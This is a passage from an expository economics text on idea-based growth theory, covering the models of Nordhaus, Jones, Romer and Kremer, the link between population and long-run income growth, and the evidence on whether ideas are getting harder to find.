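The idea in this example is the design itself. A printed copy of the blueprint is a rival good, and so is the time of a scientist who has learned the design, since she can work on only one project at a time. More education therefore differs from more ideas, because a skill raises the output of the person who has it, while an idea can raise everyone's.

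Population matters because people can share ideas without dividing them. If twice as many workers share ten machines, each has half as much machinery, but if they share ten ideas, each still has all ten. Output per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, not the number of ideas per person, and a larger population can produce a larger total. William Petty, an English writer on taxation, had noticed the advantage of a larger population in 1682, writing that an ingenious and curious man is more likely to turn up among 4 million people than among 400.

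### The model in two equations

Jones reduces the 1960s models to their simplest form, in which labour is the only input besides ideas. Some people make goods and the rest do research. The first equation gives the output of goods:

output = A^σ × production workers

Here A is the stock of ideas, and σ (sigma) is how strongly output per person responds to it. Doubling the stock of ideas doubles output per person if σ is 1, and raises it by 41 percent if σ is ½.

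The second equation is the idea production function, which gives the number of new ideas per year:

new ideas per year = ν × researchers × A^φ

The constant ν sets how productive research is in general. The exponent φ (phi) measures how strongly the flow of new ideas responds to the existing stock. If φ is positive, earlier discoveries help researchers make new ones. If φ is negative, each new discovery is harder than the last because researchers find the easy ones first. If φ is 0, the two effects cancel, and the size of the stock doesn't affect how many ideas a researcher finds each year.

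We are unlikely to run out of *possible* ideas. Twenty steps in a manufacturing process can be ordered in so many ways that someone trying one every second since the universe began would have covered less than a fifth. The economist George Akerlof is said to have replied to a calculation of this kind, "Yes, but how many of them are like chicken ice cream?" The number of combinations does not show how hard it is to find the useful ones, so we can infer little about φ from it.

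Two assumptions complete the model. A fixed share of people does research, and population grows at a constant rate n, which the economist takes as given. Since the share of people making goods is also fixed, output per person is proportional to A^σ, and its growth rate is σ times the growth rate of ideas. Dividing the second equation by A gives that growth rate:

growth rate of ideas = ν × researchers ÷ A^(1−φ)

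As long as φ is below 1, a larger stock of ideas pulls the growth rate down, because the same number of new ideas is a smaller percentage of a larger stock. More researchers pull it up. The growth rate stays constant only when the two forces balance, which requires A^(1−φ) to grow exactly as fast as the number of researchers. The number of researchers grows at n, and A^(1−φ) grows at (1−φ) times the growth rate of ideas. Ideas must therefore grow at n/(1−φ), and so:

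long-run growth of output per person = σ × n ÷ (1−φ)

In this model, long-run growth in income per person depends on population growth. If population grows by 1 percent a year and σ = 1, income per person grows by 1 percent a year when φ = 0 and by 2 percent when φ = ½. If population does not grow, long-run income growth is zero whatever the values of σ and φ.

The table shows how an economy approaches its long-run growth rate. Each case has 100 researchers in year 0, and each researcher finds one idea a year (φ = 0 and ν = 1). With σ equal to 1, the percentages are also the growth rates of output per person.

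| Year | 1,000 ideas at the start, constant population | 1,000 ideas at the start, population growing 1% a year | 20,000 ideas at the start, population growing 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 1.7% | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 0.9% | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| 200 | 0.5% | 1.1% | 0.9% |

With a constant population, researchers find 100 ideas every year and people's incomes rise by the same amount each year, as in Philippon's additive account of productivity, so percentage growth falls towards zero. With a growing population, income growth moves towards 1 percent, whether it starts above or below that rate, and takes a century or more to get close.

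The share of people who do research does not appear in the formula for long-run growth. If a country doubled that share, ideas would grow faster for a time, and then growth would drift back to the rate set by population. Income would be permanently higher than it would otherwise have been.

### Who pays for the research

Jones's short version takes the share of researchers as given and leaves out why anyone would pay them. Increasing returns make this hard to explain. In the first equation, an extra production worker adds A^σ to output. If competition forces firms to pay workers what they add, the total wage bill is A^σ times the number of workers, which equals total output. A firm that also paid for ideas would therefore make a loss.

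In *Toward A Theory of Inventive Activity and Capital Accumulation* (1966), Karl Shell, then at MIT, proposed public funding of invention. He called technical knowledge a "public good of production" and noted that its price under competition is zero. In his model, the government taxes output at a constant rate and spends the money on invention. He had in mind American practice, in which the Department of Agriculture ran research stations and the Department of Defense paid private firms their costs plus a fixed fee.

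In Nordhaus's model, private inventors do the research instead, because they can charge for the use of an invention until its patent expires. After that, anyone can use the invention for free, and it adds to the stock of knowledge that the whole economy uses in production. The choice between taxes and patents affects how much research an economy does, but not its long-run growth rate, because the formula for that rate does not contain the research share.

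### The same result from other models

Kenneth Arrow had reached a similar result in 1962 without any researchers. In his model, people learn by doing: productivity depends on how much investment the economy has made so far, because each new machine gives people experience. Suppose that a 1 percent rise in accumulated investment raises productivity by m percent. In steady growth, accumulated investment grows as fast as total output, which is n plus the growth of output per person, g. So g = m × (n + g), which gives

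g = m × n ÷ (1−m)

If m is ½ and population grows by 1 percent a year, income per person also grows by 1 percent a year. If population is constant, income per person stops growing. Romer (1990), in a paper for the Brookings Institution, credits Arrow with explicitly deriving that output per person grows faster when population grows faster.

Population matters in Arrow's model because more people produce and invest more, and in Nordhaus's because more people invent more. Shell accepted that people learn from investment, but objected that Arrow's model leaves out research spending, which can also increase knowledge.

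In 1966, Edmund Phelps published a model that included deliberate research and found that growth depended on population growth in the same way. According to Jones, neither Phelps nor Nordhaus was sure how seriously to take this finding, and Nordhaus called it a "peculiar result". It conflicted with Solow's model, in which faster population growth doesn't affect the long-run growth rate of income per person but lowers its level, because each year's investment has to equip more new workers.

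By 1968, Phelps had concluded that people would be far poorer without the rapid population growth of the past, which he credited with an enormous number of inventions. He wrote that he would refuse to rerun history with half the population, chosen at random, "for fear of losing Mozart in the process."

Phelps's thought experiment is a good illustration of nonrivalry, since everyone can listen to Mozart. But it counts only one effect of population. Half as many people would also have had twice as much land each, and neither of Jones's equations contains land. If d again measures how strongly a larger population lowers wages, as in the English estimates, wages grow at

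σ × n ÷ (1−φ) − d × n

Population growth then raises wages in the long run only if σ/(1−φ) is greater than d. This condition is easy to satisfy in a modern economy, where land matters little, but it may not have been in a farming economy with few inventors and slow communication.

### A steady rate, not an accelerating one

In Nordhaus's model, if the population growth rate n is constant, income per person grows at a constant rate in the long run, and total output grows at that rate plus n. Neither rate rises as the economy gets larger. With population growing at 1 percent and σ/(1−φ) equal to 2, income per person grows at 2 percent and total output at about 3 percent, close to the modern figures.

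An economy that starts below its long-run growth rate will accelerate for a while, as the last column of the table shows, but only up to that rate. Growth can also accelerate if population growth does. Population growth rose greatly in the centuries before 1968, so the model produces accelerating income when given the historical population figures. But the model takes the rise in population growth as an input and does not explain it. Later models explain it by making population respond to income.

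Shell's model shows how acceleration can arise even with a fixed number of workers. In his economy, research uses a share of output, and output is proportional to the stock of knowledge. The growth rate of knowledge is then

r × f(k) − ρ

where r is the share of output that goes into successful research, ρ is the rate at which knowledge is lost as one generation of workers replaces another, and f(k) is output per worker for each unit of knowledge, which rises with capital per worker, k.

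If the economy starts with enough knowledge and capital, knowledge grows. More knowledge raises output, which lets the economy build more capital, and more capital makes knowledge grow faster. In Shell's words, the economy "explodes". If it starts with too little, people forget faster than they invent, output falls, and the economy decays. A single balancing path separates the two outcomes, and the smallest push to either side starts an explosion or a decline.

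In the same paper, Shell considered an economy run by a planning board. There he assumed diminishing returns, so that doubling both knowledge and capital less than doubles output per worker. Under the board's best plan, knowledge and capital approach fixed levels and growth ends. With a fixed labour force, then, changing one assumption about returns can turn explosive growth into no growth. Nordhaus's model produces steady growth because φ below 1 prevents an explosion and population growth prevents a halt by supplying more researchers. The research input in his kind of model is people, and higher output does not create more of them.

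### What the evidence of the time showed

Nordhaus tested his theory with patent data. *Discussion* (1969), a comment printed in the same issue of the *American Economic Review*, covers two of his tests. In the first, he did not find the expected relation between inventive activity and productivity growth, though *Discussion* adds that the number of patents may not be a good measure of invention. In the second, he did find a relation between economic activity and invention.

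The positive result supports the view, still fairly new at the time, that invention responds to economic conditions. But the population result depends on a relation from invention to productivity, which Nordhaus did not find.

The discussant's doubt about patents is reasonable, since one patent may cover the transistor and another a slightly better hinge. But even with a perfect count of ideas and a correct model, comparing yearly inventions with yearly growth would show no positive relation, because in the steady state the number of new ideas per year keeps rising while the growth rate stays constant. In the example with population growing at 1 percent, researchers find nearly three times as many ideas in year 100 as in year 0, yet growth does not rise. Nordhaus's negative result is therefore not evidence against the model, but such data could not have confirmed it either.

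Comparing population growth with productivity growth directly does not help much either, because an idea found in one country can be used in any other, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences stresses. The n in the formula is therefore the growth rate of the whole population that contributes to a shared stock of ideas. A country whose population grows quickly gets no special advantage, and may have trouble equipping its new workers. The *negative* correlation that Romer was trying to explain, between growth of the labour force and growth of productivity, is thus weaker evidence against Arrow and Nordhaus than it looks.

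That leaves the world as a whole, which is a single case. In De Long's figures, population growth and growth in output per person rose together after 1950 and fell together after 1975. The formula predicts roughly this pattern, but the adjustment to a new long-run rate should take far longer than 25 years, and much of the postwar growth was catch-up. His figures before 1820 cannot be used to test the formula because he derived them from population.

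### Why the work lapsed, and what later models took from it

Growth theory went out of fashion soon after Nordhaus's article. Spear and Young (2017), in *Endogenous Growth Theory and Models*, date the "first wave" of models that explain technical progress to 1952–1973. They quote Nicholas Stern's judgement that research on growth theory had "more or less stopped" by the early 1970s, and Stanley Fischer's that it got little attention for almost two decades. Jones writes that by the mid-1980s many graduate programmes no longer taught the insights of the 1960s.

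Jones attributes this partly to a lack of tools. Economists knew that increasing returns were incompatible with perfect competition, but they had no convenient way to model an economy in which firms have some power over prices. Michael Spence supplied one in 1976, and Avinash Dixit and Joseph Stiglitz another in 1977. The lack of tools can only be part of the explanation, since nearly ten more years passed before Paul Romer's papers of 1986 to 1990 revived the field. The weak results with patents were probably another reason.

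Julian Simon, an economist at the University of Illinois, kept arguing for the link between population and invention in the public debate about population growth. In *The Technological Progress Function and Labor Force Size*, Simon (1980) built a model from the number of potential inventors and the number of things around them that might prompt an invention. He used it to compare how population growth adds to the stock of ideas with how it reduces it.

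Later growth models take from this work a production function with constant returns to labour and capital and increasing returns once ideas are included. Shell, Phelps and Nordhaus all used some form of it. Later models also take the formula that ties long-run growth to n, which Jones revived in 1995 with a more general idea production function.

Most of the explanation of how a market pays for ideas comes from Romer. He distinguished nonrivalry from excludability, the ability to stop others from using an idea, through a patent or secrecy. A firm that can exclude others can charge more than the cost of making one more copy, and the profit repays the cost of the research. Nordhaus had patents in his model twenty years earlier, but Romer fitted them into a complete model of the economy, using tools from Spence, Dixit and Stiglitz. Romer and Nordhaus shared the Nobel prize in 2018, Romer for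 his work on ideas and Nordhaus for his work on the economics of climate change.

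## Jones's ideas model and the steady growth of the United States

When Romer and others revived growth theory around 1990, they left Nordhaus's link between income growth and population growth out of their models. Charles Jones restored it in 1995 because the new models implied that American growth should have sped up, but it had not.

### The idea production function

Jones's model has two equations. The first gives the output of goods, as in the simplified Nordhaus model:

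Y = A^σ · L_Y

Y is output, A is the stock of ideas, L_Y is the number of people who make goods, and σ is how strongly output per person responds to ideas. The second equation gives the number of new ideas per year:

dA/dt = ν · L_A^λ · A^φ

L_A is the number of researchers, and ν sets how productive research is in general. The new term, λ (lambda), accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas. If λ is ½, twice as many researchers find only 41 percent more.

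The exponent φ has the same meaning as in the Nordhaus model. If the stock of ideas doubles while the number of researchers stays the same, they find twice as many new ideas a year when φ is 1, the same number when φ is 0, and a quarter as many when φ is −2.

Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of ideas:

growth rate of ideas = ν · L_A^λ ÷ A^(1−φ)

### Romer's assumption and the evidence against it

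Romer's 1990 model of technological change sets both λ and φ to 1. The stock of ideas then drops out of the last equation, and the growth rate is simply ν times the number of researchers. This result is attractive because a fixed number of researchers can keep an economy growing at a constant rate forever, without population growth, and a subsidy that doubles their number permanently doubles the growth rate. But the model also implies that growth speeds up whenever the number of researchers rises, which economists call a scale effect.

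Jones argued in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995) that the record of the industrial economies contradicts this prediction. According to his *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (2002), the number of scientists and engineers working in research and development (R&D) in France, West Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States rose by 4.8 percent a year between 1950 and 1993, or about eightfold. On Romer's assumption, American growth should have risen from about 2 percent a year to about 16 percent.

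American output per person grew by 1.75 percent a year from 1870 to 1929 and by 1.95 percent a year from 1950 to 1994. Within the second period, growth slowed from 2.20 percent in the 1950s and 1960s to 1.74 percent after 1970, while the number of researchers kept rising.

The prediction still fails with a lower λ, unless λ is very low. With λ at ½, eight times as many researchers would still have nearly tripled the growth rate. Research may take years to affect production, but the delay would have to be very long to hide an effect this large. Economists have mostly accepted that the prediction fails, and *New results and a model of scale effects on growth* treats the lack of support for scale effects across developed countries as an established fact.

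### The long-run rate when φ is below 1

Jones kept Romer's framework but let φ be less than 1. As in the Nordhaus model, growth then settles at the rate that keeps the two halves of the fraction, L_A^λ and A^(1−φ), growing equally fast. In the long run researchers cannot multiply faster than the population, because they are part of it, so their number grows at the population growth rate n. This gives

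long-run growth of output per person = σ · λ · n ÷ (1−φ)

This is the same as Nordhaus's result except for λ. With σ and λ equal to 1, φ equal to −2 and population growing by 1 percent a year, the formula gives a growth rate of 1 percent divided by 3, or a third of a percent a year. At that rate, income would take about 210 years to double, compared with 35 years at 2 percent. Economists call this growth semi-endogenous because it comes from deliberate research but its long-run rate depends on population growth.

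Jones writes the combination σλ/(1−φ) as γ (gamma). Long-run growth is γ times n, so it depends on σ, λ and φ only through γ. One can estimate γ by dividing the growth rate of productivity by the growth rate of the number of researchers. From 1950 to 1993, American productivity grew by 1.46 percent a year and the number of researchers in the five countries by 4.83 percent, which gives a γ of 0.30.

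We can learn much less about φ from the same data, because nobody can count ideas directly. If γ is one third, φ is −2 when σ and λ are both 1, −½ when σ is 1 and λ is ½, and +¼ when σ is ¼ and λ is 1. In the last case, past discoveries help researchers. The forecast for long-run growth is the same in all three cases.

### How temporary forces can produce steady growth

Actual American growth has been about six times what the formula gives. Jones attributes the difference to the formula's assumption that the research share and the level of education are constant, when both were still changing in the United States. Between 1950 and 1993 the share of workers doing research in the five leading economies rose more than fourfold, and the average schooling of American adults aged 25 and over rose from about 8.5 years to 12.5.

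A single rise in the research share raises growth temporarily. If the share keeps rising, each new boost adds to what is left of the earlier ones, and growth can hold steady well above its long-run rate. Jones calls this a constant growth path, as distinct from a balanced growth path, which could continue forever. A chart of output looks the same on either path, so the straight line for the United States doesn't show which one the country is on.

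To find out how much of American growth was temporary, Jones split it into parts. Studies of wages suggest that an extra year of schooling makes a worker about 7 percent more productive, and average schooling rose by 0.09 years annually, so education contributed about 0.6 percentage points to annual growth. For research, Jones chose the value of γ (0.27) that made all the parts add up to actual growth, then multiplied it by the growth of the research share and by the growth of the labour force.

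*The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) gives a rougher version with two more sources of growth. One is the entry of women into paid work, which helped raise the employed share of the population from about 55 to 62 percent. The other is a decline in misallocation, the use of labour and capital where they are less productive. Discrimination had kept many talented women and Black Americans out of the jobs they would have done best, and its decline may have added 0.3 percentage points a year to growth.

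| Source of growth (percentage points a year) | 2002 version: output per hour, 1950–1993 | 2022 version: output per person since 1950 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital relative to output | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Education | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Share of people in work | not counted | 0.2 |
| Less misallocation | not counted | 0.3 |
| Rising research share | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Population or labour force growth | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Total | 2.0 | 2.0 |

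In both versions, population growth supplies only about 15 percent of the total. Nearly all the rest comes from things that have a ceiling. People cannot spend more than their whole lives in school, and the research share cannot exceed 100 percent.

The agreement between the columns is weaker support than it looks, because Jones inferred one of the terms from the others. For the 2022 version, he assumed γ is one third and the labour force grows by 1 percent a year, then inferred how fast the research share must have risen to account for the rest. If γ were 1, labour force growth would explain the whole percentage point that ideas contribute, the research share would explain none of it, and long-run growth would be 1 percent a year.

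Some evidence supports values that high. Jones cites a study of European immigration to the United States between 1880 and 1920 that puts γ between 0.7 and 1.3, and a study of Germans resettled in West Germany after the Second World War that puts it at 0.89. These studies compare regions, and a region may gain partly by drawing business away from its neighbours, which would make these estimates too high for a whole economy. A γ of 0.89 is also hard to reconcile with the growth in the number of researchers, since annual growth of 4.8 percent would have raised productivity by over 4 percent a year.

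The two kinds of evidence could be consistent if official counts overstate how fast research has grown, which is possible. Companies have turned informal tinkering into formal R&D over time, and the American definition covers only science and engineering work that needs the equivalent of a four-year degree, so it probably left out the young Steve Jobs and Bill Gates. If the research share really rose half as fast as the counts suggest, γ would be 0.43, and population growth would explain a quarter of American growth. Long-run growth would then be about half a percent a year, still far below 2 percent.

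Conventional growth accounting gives research a much smaller role. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put research's contribution at about 0.2 percentage points a year, against the 1.3 points that the research share and the labour force contribute together in the 2002 version. The Bureau left out federally funded research and assumed that R&D loses almost 9 percent of its value each year. Without those two choices, and in comparable units, Jones gets 0.6 to 1.9 points, depending on the return to research. So 1.3 is plausible, but the range is wide enough that any such figure is rough.

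It is harder to explain why several temporary forces together produced growth of about 2 percent a year for a century and a half. The detailed data begin only in 1950, though school enrolment and the share of engineers in the workforce had been rising since about 1900. For the nineteenth century, the economic historian Paul David attributed much of American growth to rising investment in physical capital. When that rise ended, education and research replaced it as a source of growth, and growth did not fall.

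A new source of growth may take over again. But if one source replaced another in time only by chance, the long steady record is weaker evidence for another century of 2 percent growth than it seems. The more cautious of Davidson's two extrapolations extends the American record to 2100. On Jones's account, it may be too high, leaving aside whether AI could raise growth.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

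The case against Romer's φ of 1 rested at first on totals for whole economies. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, looked for the same pattern in particular industries, products and firms. They start from an identity:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Research productivity here is the percentage growth that each researcher produces. If φ is 1, it should stay constant. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" found it falling in almost every case it examined.

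Their best-known case is Moore's Law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years, or growth of about 35 percent a year. Chip makers kept up this pace from the early 1970s on, but the research effort required grew by about 7 percent a year, to 18 times its initial level. If λ is 1, then 1−φ is 7/35, or 0.2.

Bloom and colleagues made the same calculation for crop yields, for deaths from cancer and heart disease, and for individual firms. The table gives some of the results, again with λ equal to 1. The last column follows from the model, in which research effort must rise by a factor of 2^(1−φ) each time a technology doubles to keep it growing at the same percentage rate.

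| Case | 1−φ | φ | Research effort needed after a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors on a chip | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.15 times as much |
| American economy | about 3 | about −2 | 8 times |
| Corn and soybeans | about 6 or 7 | about −5 or −6 | 64 to 128 times |

Moore's Law, the usual example of ideas getting harder to find, is the mildest case in the study, because the 18-fold rise in research effort was spread over about twenty doublings of chip density. Crop breeding required a much larger increase in research effort for each doubling of yields.

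Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the study, asks why percentage growth per researcher should be the benchmark. For chips, the finding reverses if the benchmark is instead the number of transistors each engineer adds to a chip per year. That number was tens of thousands of times higher around 2010 than in 1971, so by this measure ideas had become much easier to find.

Measuring productivity gains in absolute rather than percentage terms makes much less difference for the whole economy. American productivity nearly doubled between 1950 and 1993 while its percentage growth stayed roughly constant, so the absolute yearly gain also nearly doubled. But the number of researchers rose eightfold, so the absolute gain per researcher still fell by about three quarters.

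Measurement is a more serious worry. Productivity depends on more than ideas. In Italy and Spain it declined for two decades, and nobody attributes that to lost knowledge. Most measured R&D takes place in manufacturing, which employs less than 10 percent of American workers, yet the economy-wide estimate compares research effort with productivity in all industries. The American statistics also treat software and R&D as ordinary capital, which removes part of their effect from measured productivity. Such problems could change the economy-wide estimate of φ substantially, but they could hardly raise it to 1, because the number of researchers rose many times over while growth did not rise.

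The study does not forecast stagnation, although readers outside economics have sometimes taken it that way. If φ is below 1, research productivity falls every year even in an economy that grows steadily forever, and a growing number of researchers makes up for the decline. Stagnation follows only if the number of researchers stops growing.

### Rival models with many product lines

Alwyn Young, Pietro Peretto and Peter Howitt each found a way to keep φ at 1 without predicting that growth would accelerate. In their models, φ is 1 within each product line, and a larger economy has more product lines. If the numbers of researchers and lines both double, each line has as many researchers as before and improves at the same rate.

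*Growth Without Scale Effects* (Young 1995) uses contraceptives as an example. A larger market supports more types, which makes the average consumer better off because more people find one that suits them. But someone then has to improve each type separately, so total R&D rises without increasing growth. More variety can even slow growth if it reduces the payoff from improving any one product.

If these models are right, the outlook for growth is much better than in Jones's model. An economy with a constant population and a constant number of researchers per product line could grow at 2 percent a year indefinitely, and a permanent increase in the research share would permanently raise the growth rate.

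Bloom and colleagues collected their cases partly to test this idea, and the results count against it. Research effort on chips and on corn rose many times over within what look like single product lines, but neither technology improved any faster. A defender could answer that "computer chips" covers a growing number of different products. That may be true, but it is hard to test if defenders can divide any technology into as many lines as the theory requires.

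The rise in the research share is a second difficulty for the models. If the number of product lines had only kept pace with the population, a fourfold rise in the share would have put four times as many researchers on each line and quadrupled the growth rate. The models can avoid this result only if the number of lines grew much faster than the population.

The number of lines also has to rise in exact proportion to the number of researchers. If it rises with the number of researchers to the power 0.9, an eightfold increase in researchers puts 23 percent more of them on each line, and growth goes from 2 percent to about 2.5. As research expands further, growth rises without limit. If the power is 1.1, growth falls toward zero instead. Population also still matters in these models. *Growth* (Jones 1998), a review of models with and without scale effects, concludes that the size of the population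 generally affects either the long-run growth rate or the long-run level of income.

### The knife-edge objection

Critics have made the same complaint about growth theory in general. Constant exponential growth requires some quantity in the model to grow in exact proportion to its own level, and it is hard to see why the economy should satisfy that condition. In Romer's model, the condition is that φ equals 1. If the number of researchers is constant, growth slows toward zero when φ is slightly below 1, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date when φ is slightly above 1.

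How much the knife-edge matters depends on the time horizon. Over a period as long as the American record, φ only has to be close to 1. Suppose that growth starts at 2 percent and the number of researchers never changes. After 150 years, growth is 1.7 percent if φ is 0.95 and 2.4 percent if φ is 1.05, and in the second case it doesn't become infinite for another 850 years. The eightfold rise in researchers is a much bigger problem for Romer's model than the knife-edge.

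Robert Lucas's 1988 model has its own version of the condition. Growth comes from people's skills, which can rise without limit if each generation builds on the last in exact proportion. Jones objects that a child whose parents have twice as much skill as another child's would then have to learn twice as much in an hour of school. There is essentially no evidence for that. If each year of schooling raises productivity by a fixed percentage, better education raises the level of income but cannot keep raising it forever, because people live only so many years. Improving researchers' skills is therefore unlikely to substitute indefinitely for adding more researchers.

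Jones's own model also contains such an equation, for population. Each year's increase is n times the number of people already alive, so population grows exponentially. Jones defends this assumption in two ways. First, population growth is a historical fact, so one can take it as given and ask what it implies for income. Second, living things reproduce in proportion to their numbers. Bacteria that double every 20 minutes, for example, would equal the mass of the Earth in two days if nothing stopped them.

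The second answer explains why the population equation has the form it does, but steady growth also requires n to stay constant. It may not, because bacteria run out of food and people choose how many children to have. The model explains why a growing population brings growing income, but it gives no reason to expect either to keep growing.

### Growth as population slows or shrinks

Taken at face value, the accounting implies that American growth will eventually fall from 2 percent a year to about 0.3 percent. The timing depends on when the temporary sources of growth run out and how long their effects last. If the research share stopped rising today, with λ at 1, φ at −2 and population growing by 1 percent a year, the contribution of ideas would start at 1 percent a year and fall halfway to its long-run value of a third of a percent in about 29 years. If φ were 0.8 for the whole economy,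 as it is for chips, the adjustment could take a century or two.

Some of the slowdown may have begun. Americans born in recent decades seem to be getting slightly less schooling than those born in the 1970s, who averaged almost 14 years. Research employment in the United States grew by 3.4 percent a year from 1981 to 2003 and by 2.1 percent from 2003 to 2018. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, growth slowed from 4.1 to 2.8 percent. With China and Russia included, it slowed only from 3.2 to 3.0 percent, though it is unclear how much of China's research extends the frontier and how much helps China catch up.

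The research share could also rise much further. The world has more than 7 billion people and, on official counts, fewer than 10 million researchers. China and India each have more people than the United States, western Europe and Japan combined, and many of their potential inventors have lacked education and opportunity. In the United States, women made up less than 12 percent of inventors on patents in 2016. Jones estimates that increasing the number of researchers worldwide by a factor of three to seven could add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points a year to growth over the next century. Growth may therefore not fall to 0.3 percent for several generations, even without machines that do research.

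Population growth of 1 percent a year is an optimistic assumption. A population replaces itself when women have an average of about 2.1 children. From 2015 to 2020 the average was 1.3 in Italy, 1.7 in China and 1.8 in the United States, though it was 2.5 worldwide.

If the number of researchers shrinks at a constant rate η (eta), the stock of ideas does not grow more and more slowly forever. It approaches a fixed limit:

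final stock ÷ present stock = (1 + (1−φ) · g ÷ (λ·η))^(1/(1−φ))

Here g is the present growth rate of ideas. If ideas now grow by 1 percent a year, the number of researchers falls by 1 percent a year, λ is 1 and φ is −2, the limit is the cube root of 4, or about 1.6. With σ equal to 1, income per person would rise by about 60 percent and then level off, while the population shrank towards zero. Jones calls this outcome the empty planet.

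This is because a shrinking population will do only a finite amount of research. If the number of researchers falls by 1 percent a year, all their future work adds up to only 100 years of research at today's level. Even if φ equals 1, as Romer assumed, income in this example stops growing at 2.7 times its present level.

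## How population and ideas together speed up growth

The models of Nordhaus and Jones take population growth as given, so they cannot explain why growth was so slow before 1800. Other economists have addressed this by letting population respond to output. More people produce more ideas, ideas raise the output of the same land, and higher output supports more people, who produce ideas even faster.

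### How fixed land holds down income

The idea that higher output leads to a larger population goes back to Thomas Malthus's 1798 essay on population. It depends on two assumptions: population grows faster when people are better off, and each extra worker adds less output than the one before because land is fixed.

Ashraf and Galor (2011) model this in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*. Parents spend a fixed share of their income on children, and each surviving child costs a fixed amount. If the share is a quarter and a child costs $100, an adult who earns $400 raises one child. Each child has a single parent in the model, so the population stays constant. It grows if people earn more than $400 and shrinks if they earn less.

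Suppose a better plough raises everyone's income by 20 percent, to $480. Each adult raises 1.2 children, so the next generation is 20 percent larger but has the same land. If a 1 percent larger population lowers income by a third of a percent, that generation earns about $452. The next two generations earn $434 and $422. Income gradually falls back to $400, and the population ends up 73 percent larger than before the plough.

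The $400 depends only on what a child costs and how much parents spend on children. It can be more than a person needs to survive, and it can differ between countries. Better technology raises income only until population catches up, so its long-run effect is a larger population. English records show that real populations caught up much more slowly than in this example.

### Kremer's prediction

Kremer, in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), added the step from people to ideas. With land fixed, income per person is

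income per person = A^σ ÷ P^d

where A is the stock of ideas, P is population, and d is how strongly a larger population depresses income, as in the English estimates. Kremer assumes that population adjusts at once, so income never leaves its Malthusian level. A^σ must then grow exactly as fast as P^d, which gives

growth rate of population = (σ ÷ d) × growth rate of ideas

If σ is 1 and d is a third, population grows three times as fast as the stock of ideas, and doubling that stock supports eight times as many people.

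Kremer also assumes that each person is equally likely to invent something, however many others there are, and that past ideas help inventors in full proportion (λ and φ both equal 1). Ideas then grow at ν × P, and substituting this into the last equation gives

growth rate of population = (σν ÷ d) × P

Population growth is therefore proportional to population. This is hyperbolic growth with B equal to 1.

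The prediction is unusual enough to be worth testing. If technology improved at a constant rate regardless of population, a Malthusian population would grow exponentially, at a rate unrelated to its size. Biologists expect animal populations with a limited food supply to grow more slowly as their numbers rise.

### How well the prediction fits

Kremer tested the model on 37 periods between one million BCE and 1990, using population estimates mostly from McEvedy and Jones's atlas. He compared the population at the start of each period with its average growth rate over that period. Each additional billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more growth a year, and population accounted for 92 percent of the variation in growth rates. The fitted line passed almost exactly through the origin, as the model requires.

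The slope barely changed when Kremer dropped the data before 200 BCE or gave longer periods more weight, though the weighting cut the share of variation explained to 62 percent. Deevey's population series and Colin Clark's gave nearly the same slope. When Kremer let growth depend on population raised to any power, the best-fitting power was between 0.9 and 1.4, depending on the specification.

Random errors in the population data should have worked against Kremer. If the estimate for some date is too low, growth after that date looks too fast, so small populations seem to grow quickly. Errors that come from a compiler's beliefs are more serious. Kremer thought McEvedy and Jones pictured population as levelling off between major inventions, which would also have worked against him. But Guinnane found that McEvedy and Jones defended their figure for the year 1 because it fitted an accelerating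 curve.

The 92 percent figure makes the early record look better than it is. The table compares growth in Kremer's data with the growth his slope predicts when the tiny intercept is left out.

| Start of period | Population (millions) | Predicted growth per year | Growth in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | 0.002% | 0.005% |
| 4000 BCE | 7 | 0.004% | 0.07% |
| 1000 BCE | 50 | 0.03% | 0.14% |
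| 1 CE | 170 | 0.09% | 0.06% |
| 200 | 190 | 0.10% | 0.00% |
| 1200 | 360 | 0.19% | 0.00% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.22% | 0.25% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.47% | 0.58% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.85% | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 1.58% | 2.02% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 2.33% | 1.81% |

The equation predicts growth well from 1500 to 1900 but poorly before that. At the predicted rates, population would have taken about 47,000 years to rise from 4 million to 170 million, compared with 10,000 in the atlas. It would then have taken only about 1,000 years to reach its 1900 level, compared with the actual 1,900. Neither error affects the overall fit much, because early growth rates were so small. The predicted growth rate for 4000 BCE is wrong by a factor of nearly twenty, but by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

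Kremer suggests that one of these failures, the unusually fast growth before 200 BCE in some of his tests, may reflect the settlement of new land, biological evolution or chance. He attributes the worst later failures to disasters. The Mongol conquests reduced China's population from 115 million to 86 million during the thirteenth century, the Black Death killed a third of Europe, and the Thirty Years' War coincided with the fall of the Ming dynasty. The shortfall since 1970 arose instead because people have had fewer children as they have grown richer.

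These explanations are reasonable, but if disasters can explain away any period of slow growth, it is hard to say what historical record would count against the model. *Population, technological progress and the evolution of innovative potential*, a post by Collins (2013), adds that shocks should have lasting effects. In Kremer's model, a change of climate that reduces how many people the land can feed slows population growth and invention to the rates they had when population was last that small.

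Kremer compares average population growth over very long periods to show that the acceleration began before the Industrial Revolution. Population grew by less than 0.001 percent a year before 10,000 BCE, by 0.037 percent from then to the year 1, and by 0.073 percent from the year 1 to 1600. The first increase is far too large for errors in the data to explain. The second depends on the atlas's figure of 170 million people in the year 1. Kremer's appendix also lists John Durand's estimate of about 300 million. With that figure, growth would have slowed slightly, from 0.043 percent a year before the year 1 to 0.037 percent after it.

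### Regions cut off by the rising sea

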